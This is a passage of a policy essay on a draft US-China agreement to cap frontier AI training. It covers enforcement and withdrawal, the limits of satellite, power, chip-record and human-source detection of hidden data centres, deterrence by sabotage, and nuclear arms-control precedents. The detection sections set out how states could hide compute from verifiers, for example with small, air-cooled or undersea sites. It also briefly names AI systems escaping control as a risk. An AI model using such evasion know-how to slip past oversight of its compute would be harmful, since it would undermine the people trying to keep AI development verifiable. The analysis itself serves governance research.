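If the hall were in the United States or China, the accused government could block an inspection in the coalition with its own vote, whereas in the ISIA it could be outvoted. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement and any call for sanctions, because the council decides both and the draft does not make the accused state abstain. Routine monitoring of its declared sites would continue but would not cover this hall, which is undeclared.

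The difference is smaller in practice, because the ISIA has no troops either and could not force its way into a Chinese military base after winning a vote. But if China refused entry after losing the vote, every member would see it break the treaty. In the coalition, China could lawfully refuse by voting no, so other countries would have less reason to join in sanctions.

Scher and colleagues rely on independent intelligence to fill the gap. They think intelligence services could probably find a site of this size, and the other power would only have to establish that the undeclared chips were there. Refusing to allow inspectors would add to the suspicion, since an innocent government could clear itself by letting them in. However, an innocent government might also refuse because the building contained a codebreaking centre. The other power could therefore be fairly sure and still be wrong,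 and an inspection is the usual way to find out before taking drastic action.

The drastic options are the Protective Actions that the draft adopts from the ISIA treaty, which include seizing chips, launching cyberattacks and carrying out military strikes. Except in an emergency, a member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An appeal would not help here because the United States and China can each veto the Security Council's decisions too.

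The threat to attack data centres is believable against most countries, but less so between the United States and China. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those targets had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a government that had just lost a data centre to foreign missiles might not feel bound by this, especially if it denied having done anything wrong. Between these two powers, quiet sabotage or a trade embargo seems much more likely, and it's not obvious that either would stop a project that its government considered vital.

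Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which the two countries install switches in each other's large clusters so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They leave this out of the draft, which includes remote shutdown only as a possible tool for the council, and the council would again need consensus. Even a unilateral switch would work only on chips that the country using it had been allowed to access, so it would help if a government openly broke the agreement but not if it had a hidden data center in Inner Mongolia.

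### Acting on secret evidence

Any member, not just the two powers, could take Protective Actions without permission. The draft requires "credible evidence" but doesn't say who has to find it credible. A state that attacked would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but not its evidence. This would help an intelligence service protect an agent inside the project, but everyone else would have to take the attacker's word that the evidence was credible.

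The definitions also make it harder for an accused government to defend itself. The coalition would assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence, so a government could not excuse a secret training run by saying it wanted a better weather model.

The council would review each action afterwards and could respond if the force had been unnecessary or disproportionate. But if the United States carried out the attack, it could presumably block a finding against itself. The ISIA treaty has almost identical rules on Protective Actions, so it would not prevent a reckless strike either. But under that treaty, a state with suspicions could at least get a vote on sending inspectors first, and no single member could block the council's findings afterwards.

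Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever an agreement says, and that written conditions may restrain them. That seems right for a government that wants to look lawful. The conditions would restrain it more if it had to show its evidence before attacking, even if only to a few cleared officials from other countries.

### States outside the council

Other members would accept most of the obligations and have little say in them. They would declare their clusters, let American and Chinese inspectors judge their larger training runs, and allow the two countries to interview their researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The CTB would pass what it learned to the American and Chinese governments. The draft does not guarantee other members the same access, although the council could invite selected governments into its discussions and show them sensitive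 information.

They could raise complaints, request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their recommendations. The council could also amend the agreement by itself, and the amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed. A country that had joined could therefore be bound by changes it had not consented to, whereas under the ISIA it would at least have a vote.

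Countries still have reasons to join. Only members could own large AI clusters, as under the ISIA, but here they would not have to pay for the international staff. Countries that refuse to join could still face enforcement, because Protective Actions can also target countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once the United States and China have signed and the danger is better understood, though they acknowledge that militarily and economically strong states will join only if it suits their interests. India or France might well demand a council seat in return for joining.

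### Leaving the agreement

The coalition agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. As under the ISIA, it would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The main change is that the council would approve where any removed hardware went, while *Article XV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website leaves that to the agency. It is hard to imagine any US president leaving the coalition, since that would mean dismantling much of the country's own AI industry while China watched.

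The draft is vaguer about how the restrictions would end if they succeeded. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They also mention controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Finke (2026) examined this question for a similar compute cap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The arms-control and environmental treaties the paper surveys mostly explain how one dissatisfied state can leave, and none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

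Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the coalition draft, by contrast, the cap stays in place if the two powers disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could let the agreement expire by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension.

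The two proposals also differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke would allow a state to leave after four months in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. Under the coalition draft, a state that left for this reason would have to wait a year and give up its chips just when it wanted them. But Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, and the coalition is partly meant to do that. If no outside country posed a danger, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all.

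Neither notice period protects the remaining members much by itself. A state that kept 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run within two days of leaving, so their protection depends far more on whether it has dismantled its clusters. Dismantling them requires the cooperation of a government that has just decided the agreement is against its interests. Scher and colleagues admit that these exit terms go beyond those they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a departing state refused to dismantle anything, the coalition would have to rely on Protective Actions, which it could still take against that state after it left.

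## What intelligence agencies can and cannot detect about AI development

The coalition draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to find data centres that the other country has not declared. Published research suggests that the agencies could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide them, but would miss many sites a tenth of that size. They may well have better methods than outside researchers know about.

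*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Its other five methods require access to buildings or special features in the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides verification into three jobs: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as a violation came to need less computing power. A small data centre looks like any other building, but inspectors can still count the chips in a monitored hall however few a violation needs.

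### Chip records

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips, or one in 20, unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very generous, since a million H100s could on paper complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour.

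Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the chips, about three million, to specific buildings, though it used public information and looked only for large sites.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to do so. But 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is still about 300,000. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection. The two figures are in different units, since one newer chip can equal several H100s, but either amount would be enough for a forbidden run.

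Governments can trace a suspected state's imported AI chips with little help from that state. They can demand records from the few companies that design and make the chips, and from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three firms that produce the high-bandwidth memory in them. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But China also makes some AI chips itself, and foreign investigators would need Beijing's cooperation to check the factories' accounts.

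Export records are also flawed. In December 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia's security practices amid concerns that advanced American chips may have reached China, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026). If the US government is unsure where some of these chips went even though it restricts their export, a treaty's first count of chips would probably contain errors too.

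### Satellites and aircraft

Intelligence agencies can photograph a country by satellite without its permission, and they can recognise a large data centre in the images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, and it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove that heat. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

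Small data centres are hard to recognise in satellite pictures. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

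Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detection below that size. An agency with sharper images and more analysts might find smaller sites.

Thermal imagery can show that a building is hot, but heat alone doesn't distinguish AI chips from other machinery. The public Landsat-8 satellite has thermal pixels 100 metres across, so one pixel covers five times the area of a 2,000-square-metre building. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and would cover the same building with about 160 pixels.

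Power lines can also help reveal large data centres. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can easily see the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power. They suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Aircraft and drones could take pictures with centimetre resolution, but they would need access to the country's airspace, and the pictures would still show only the outside of the building.

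Governments without their own satellites could do some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with permits and other public records to track large American data centres. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells a similar product to companies. A country that joined the coalition without a council seat could therefore check some American and Chinese statements about large sites, though probably not about small ones.

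### Data centres under water

Thermal satellites would probably not detect a working data centre on the seabed outside shallow, calm water, because the sea would spread the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reached this conclusion in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September, for a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that would use 150 to 200 megawatts.

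Underwater microphones have a better chance, but would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of the site. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphones would usually have to be inside it, which requires permission or a covert operation. Even then, the hum of the electrical equipment would sound similar to ships' generators and wind farms. Confirming what the object was would probably take an underwater vehicle with sonar.

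The construction of an undersea data center is much easier to detect. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Repairs would create more ship traffic. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults in such clusters need someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would probably find it easier to cheat on land, but they still recommend that intelligence agencies watch for undersea sites.

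### Electricity and intercepted signals

Electricity records can reveal a building that uses a lot of power day and night. At 10 megawatts, a data centre stands out to its electricity company, but so do factories, hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses use similar amounts of power.

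Koopmanschap and Barten, unlike Wasil and colleagues, treat power monitoring as requiring cooperation, because the useful records belong to the electricity company. Scher and colleagues think governments may share these records fairly readily, since electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with satellite imagery. Suppose imagery finds 80 percent of hidden sites of a certain size and electricity records find 50 percent. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss only 10 percent of those sites. In practice, they may tend to miss the same sites, because an owner who wants to hide a building from satellites will presumably try to hide its electricity use too.

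Signals interception needs no cooperation, but it provides limited information about training because nearly all of the data that chips exchange during a run stays on the data centre's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that interception could find. Messages between managers, suppliers and officials may reveal more than the traffic between chips, and their usefulness depends more on how carefully people communicate than on how many chips they have.

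Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm what a suspicious building contains, even if it is underground. They have to be close to the building, so they are of little use in a nationwide search.

### Human sources

People can reveal a project's purpose, which overhead photographs cannot show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) concludes that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. It suggests adding financial rewards to the whistleblower protections in the coalition draft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

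Intelligence agencies can use human sources without a state's consent, although the state can try to stop its citizens from talking. Agencies are less likely to find a source in a smaller project, because fewer people know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a forbidden run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and MIRI thinks the organisers could never be sure that none of them would report it. This is a good argument that very large networks would be hard to keep secret, but it applies less to a single room with 100 chips and a dozen loyal employees.

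*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI makes high-quality technical collection cheap. However, recruiting someone inside a secret laboratory can take years, and an intelligence service cannot guarantee that it will succeed.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Detection has to be quick enough to be useful. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second under ideal conditions. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40 percent of this, or about 396 trillion. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take five years (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

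| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Good, and the site is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Fairly good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Much lower, because the cooling looks ordinary |
| 100 | Nearly 10 months | Poor |
| 16 | 5 years | Very poor |

MIRI's estimates of two years for 16 chips and 1.2 days for 10,000 imply that each chip does two and a half times as much useful work as the five-year figure assumes. Developers might achieve that by training with less precise numbers, which H100s can process faster, so five years is not a safe minimum.

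Both MIRI drafts allow 24 hours before inspectors enter. In that time, an operator with 10,000 chips could complete a third of the run, and one with 100,000 could finish it. One day's notice makes little difference to a run on 1,000 chips, but an agency is much less likely to have noticed a site that small.

Agencies can also start looking before any training begins, because an undeclared cluster is itself a violation. Building a frontier data centre took about four months in the fastest case Finke cites. This warning time is much less useful for finding chips that a state hid before the agreement began, since they may already be running.

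Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. How much of this uncertainty to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks describes training compute as "moderately transparent" and compares this choice with the negotiations that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban. Each government's demands reflected how much doubt it would tolerate, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

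### Training with fewer chips

Detection also gets harder as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which could soon let a violator finish a training run much faster or with far fewer chips.

| Years later | FLOP for the same abilities | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Chips needed to finish in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
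| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 330 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 110 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 | 120 |

After four years, a cluster small enough to need no declaration could do in a month what used to take 1,000 chips. The three-day run would need 120 chips instead of 10,000, too few to need cooling towers that a satellite could recognise. The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, which would make the small cluster illegal but no easier to find.

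The research ban is meant to slow this progress. Scher guesses that a ban with serious penalties would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one. Governments would then have decades to find the hidden chips, and many of the chips would wear out in that time. It is far from certain that progress would slow in proportion, because the best researchers may matter far more than the average and some of them might join a secret project.

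Much of this research also needs few chips. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett showing that developers worked out about half of the methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher working in secret would still need more chips to test them properly, and most large clusters would be monitored. This makes the ban easier to enforce for methods that must be tested at scale, but a government with a hidden 10,000-chip site could test its ideas there.

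### AI systems that do the research

Until recently, a secret AI project needed skilled researchers as well as chips, so intelligence services could watch a fairly small group of people, which Scher estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. If AI systems can do the research, a project needs little besides chips and a copy of a capable model.

This change is well under way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. According to the company's October securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer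 also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Verifiers who looked only for forbidden training would miss research that uses existing models to find better training methods. A hidden room with 100 H100s would need nearly ten months for a training run at the cap, but it could start this research immediately. If the research produced a better method, the next run would need fewer chips. Both MIRI drafts allow people to keep using existing models, so finding one running in a declared data centre would not prove a violation.

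Inspectors would have to know what the model was being asked to do. Scher proposes software that screens requests and answers for forbidden research, but it would work only on monitored chips. Because using a model takes relatively few chips, governments could be highly confident in this check only if they had found almost all the relevant clusters.

Automation may also make it harder to gather intelligence from human sources. A project that once needed 200 researchers might need only 20 people to supervise AI systems, leaving fewer employees for a foreign service to recruit and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but this helps only with systems that inspectors can access.

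### Who has these capabilities

The United States, China and Russia have reconnaissance satellites, interception networks and large foreign intelligence services. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. France, Israel, India and Japan also operate reconnaissance satellites. Most other countries would depend on commercial satellite images, public records and whatever intelligence their allies chose to share.

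American intelligence services already follow Chinese AI closely, though not to verify limits on its development. The CIA is giving leading American AI companies some secret intelligence about China's work to help them stay ahead, according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), which quotes a December report in the Washington Post. This appears to break with a policy against passing foreign trade secrets to American companies for commercial advantage.

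It also creates a serious problem for the coalition design. China would be asked to accept American monitoring of its data centres while the CIA briefs China's competitors. Even if the agency kept treaty information separate, Beijing would have little reason to believe it. The United States has similar worries about China. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In congressional testimony, David Feith called for a new approach to counterintelligence because private laboratories, chip factories and data-centre operators now own so much important technology.

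On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI policy task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and chief of staff Susie Wiles.

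Although the national intelligence chief leads the task force, it is mainly concerned with domestic policy. Trump asked it to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Treaty verification would be a new assignment, though Clayton's position might make it easier to direct the intelligence agencies towards it later.

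### Deterrence without a treaty body

Governments could also use surveillance to restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and later resorting to strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position.

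National governments alone would collect evidence, judge compliance and enforce the limits. They would not need to agree on inspections or reveal their sources. But Teague and colleagues note that a government must still be able to locate its rival's computing power.

A serious attempt at superintelligence is in one respect easier to detect than a breach of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, because it might use hundreds of thousands of chips, and satellites are good at finding sites that large. The laboratories also seem vulnerable to spies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study that found that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could prevent a capable state from stealing their models.

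Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that buildings and chips are poor measures of progress because a rival could make an important advance in its algorithms without building anything. Arnold also warns that aggressive spying might itself cause a crisis. David Abecassis, who helped to draft the coalition agreement, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states should set earlier limits that are easier to observe, because waiting until AI systems begin to improve themselves could leave too little time to respond.

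In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that deterrence can work without perfect information or precisely defined limits, and that governments can make the limits clearer by talking to each other. This reasonably answers the demand for certainty, since a government may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance of discovery. It is less convincing about timing, because sabotage after a model is finished may destroy the data centre but miss a copy stored elsewhere.

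Automated research makes the limit especially hard to define. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic grew within months, with no obvious moment when a foreign government should have intervened. Anthropic could estimate that share only because it had its own records, which a rival would have to steal.

Some kinds of sabotage would also be hard to recognise. According to a study described in TIME, China could quietly delay exports of generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need. American companies might not know whether the delays were sabotage or an ordinary shortage. A government could mistake an ordinary shortage for sabotage and retaliate, and without a treaty neither side would have an agreed way to check.

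## American and Russian arms treaties: verification by the parties themselves

The closest precedent for the coalition draft is the nuclear treaties that the United States made with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and listening posts and decided for itself whether the other was complying, with no international agency above them. The coalition's promises about national technical means closely follow the wording of these treaties. The arrangement lasted from 1972 until February 2026, although little of it remained by the end.

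### The bargain of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) and Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation, 2021) contain the same verification clauses. Each side would monitor the other by its own technical means, in keeping with international law, and would not interfere with the other side's means or deliberately conceal things from them.

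The promise about concealment had a large exception. Neither country had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. American negotiators evidently worried about this, because six days before the signing they stressed that the promise covered submarines in port. The same exception would matter more in an AI agreement, because everyone keeps chips indoors and a state could hide them from satellites without departing from normal practice.

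The Soviet Union had at first opposed satellite reconnaissance. It had dismissed President Eisenhower's earlier "open skies" plan for mutual overflights as legalised espionage, according to an article that the CIA released in 2004. After the first successful American reconnaissance satellite in August 1960, the Soviets tried to have the United Nations outlaw such flights, according to a declassified memo from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites. Richelson (2007) writes in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* that their objections faded once they had satellites of their own. By late 1970, Soviet negotiators wanted to protect those satellites.

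Each side therefore accepted being photographed by the other's satellites, which it could hardly prevent, in return for its own satellites being left alone. If one side blinded a satellite, the other could do the same. The arrangement depended on both sides having satellites to lose, as the United States and China do today but most countries that would join an AI agreement do not.

The treaties never mention satellites. In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite used only for verification, so that a government could challenge a violation in public without revealing its secret systems. The Nixon administration did not take up the idea, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. After the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to admit that the spy satellites existed, to make the promise of verification credible. Henry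 Kissinger, the national security adviser, refused, and for six years the government asked the public to trust a system it would not describe. In October 1978, President Carter acknowledged the satellites to reassure people who wanted a second SALT treaty but feared Soviet cheating.

### What the cameras could count

The Interim Agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo is large, takes a long time to build and cannot move. At signing, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some under construction. Neither country could start building more. They could modernise existing silos but could not enlarge them by more than 10 to 15 percent, which analysts could check by measuring photographs. In 1968, American analysts were already confident enough to declare that the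 Soviets had started no new missile complexes that year.

The United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they were much harder to count, but the Soviet Union refused, so the agreement left them out. The American delegation could only announce that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

American officials considered a ban on testing missiles with several warheads, but such a missile releases several objects in space, and so did American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in capsules. The new HEXAGON satellite would carry four of them. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported in 1969 that he and his colleagues could not define a verifiable ban that spared the satellites. Weight, speed and timing did not reliably distinguish a warhead from a film capsule.

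SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries spent the following years adding them to the missiles they were allowed to keep. Verification from a distance generally has this weakness, because negotiators limit what they can observe and the countries then compete in ways that are harder to observe. A cap on large chip clusters would similarly give governments a reason to put their effort into better algorithms.

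### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first of these agreements to include on-site inspections. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The main Soviet missile it covered, the SS-20, was mobile and easy to hide, so photographs would not have been enough to verify the ban. According to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *INF Treaty* (2021), the two countries first declared every missile and its location. Inspectors then checked the declarations and watched the destruction of all 2,692 missiles.

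For 13 years, each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a maximum of 185. They could visit only sites that the other side had declared at some point, so both governments still relied on their own intelligence to find missiles hidden elsewhere. The challenge inspections in the coalition draft would therefore go further than the INF Treaty did.

The most intrusive arrangement was at Votkinsk, a closed city west of the Urals. A factory there had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and they travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

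The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk day and night. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that they patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the factory. When a wagon large enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh, measure and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. The Soviets never knew which one the inspectors would choose, so hiding an SS-20 in any canister was risky.

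Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. Managers and officials spent nearly seven months preparing the plant. American escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more," as the US general in charge put it.

The treaty also made monitoring by satellite easier. Up to six times a year, one side could ask the other to open the roofs at a base for certain longer-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open them and bring the missiles into view, and had to keep everything in place until 12 hours after the request. An AI agreement could use the same idea, for example by requiring an operator to switch off a data hall at a time the other side chose, so that a thermal satellite could compare the hall's heat with its normal level.

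### Test data and warhead counts

Missiles on test flights transmit measurements, known as telemetry, to the ground, and each side listened to the other's. Telemetry helps analysts work out a missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry, which a photograph cannot show. But the testing side can encrypt it. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, a polemic from the 1980s, accused the Soviets of having encrypted telemetry for years and of jamming American satellites during tests. It called the encryption a breach of SALT I, which was debatable because the 1972 texts forbid deliberate concealment but do not mention telemetry.

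In 1969, an NRO officer noted that American negotiators wanted to limit missile throw-weight but had no indication of how to verify such a limit. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, made this practical by requiring them to share test data. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast the data without encryption and give the other recordings after each flight. The treaty capped the total throw-weight of each side's long-range missiles at 3,600 tonnes, according to Equipo Nizkor's copy of the text.

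New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so inspectors learned how many there were without seeing their design. The treaty kept only a small exchange of telemetry, on up to five launches a year, because it did not limit throw-weight.

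### Commissions that could only talk

Each treaty had a joint commission, but none could rule that a party had broken the treaty. The ABM Treaty's commission could "consider questions concerning compliance", receive whatever information a party volunteered and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. It had no neutral chair and no inspectors. Its two parties did not vote, so it could act only when both agreed.

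The joint commissions were good at practical work but less good at settling disputes about cheating. Within its first year, the INF commission had agreed detailed procedures for the inspectors at Votkinsk. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as a place where the parties could "theoretically" resolve questions about compliance. The national governments still judged compliance themselves. In the 1970s, American intelligence and policy groups under the National Security Council assessed the evidence, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

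The coalition's technical body would have more to do than these commissions, but it would be in much the same position on the question of whether the United States or China had cheated.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles, and large radars take so long to build that one in the wrong place would give the other side early notice of a forbidden missile defence.

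In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it would track objects in space, and an agreed interpretation of the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose. The photographs showed where the radar was and which way it pointed but could not establish its purpose.

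The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation, and the commission did not resolve the dispute. In 1987, Moscow let American congressmen visit the unfinished building, and the following year Washington said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviets dismantled it.

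Verification by the parties worked in this case, though it took six years. The rule governed where the radar could be built and which way it could face, both of which were visible from orbit, and the radar was too big to move or deny. The delay did little harm because the radar never operated. It also helped that the Soviet leadership by then cared more about getting the next treaty than about keeping the radar.

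### The 9M729 missile

Verification went much worse with the Russian 9M729 cruise missile. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 beyond that range from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but by combining them Russia developed a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range, as Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in The Diplomat's *Revealed: US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018).

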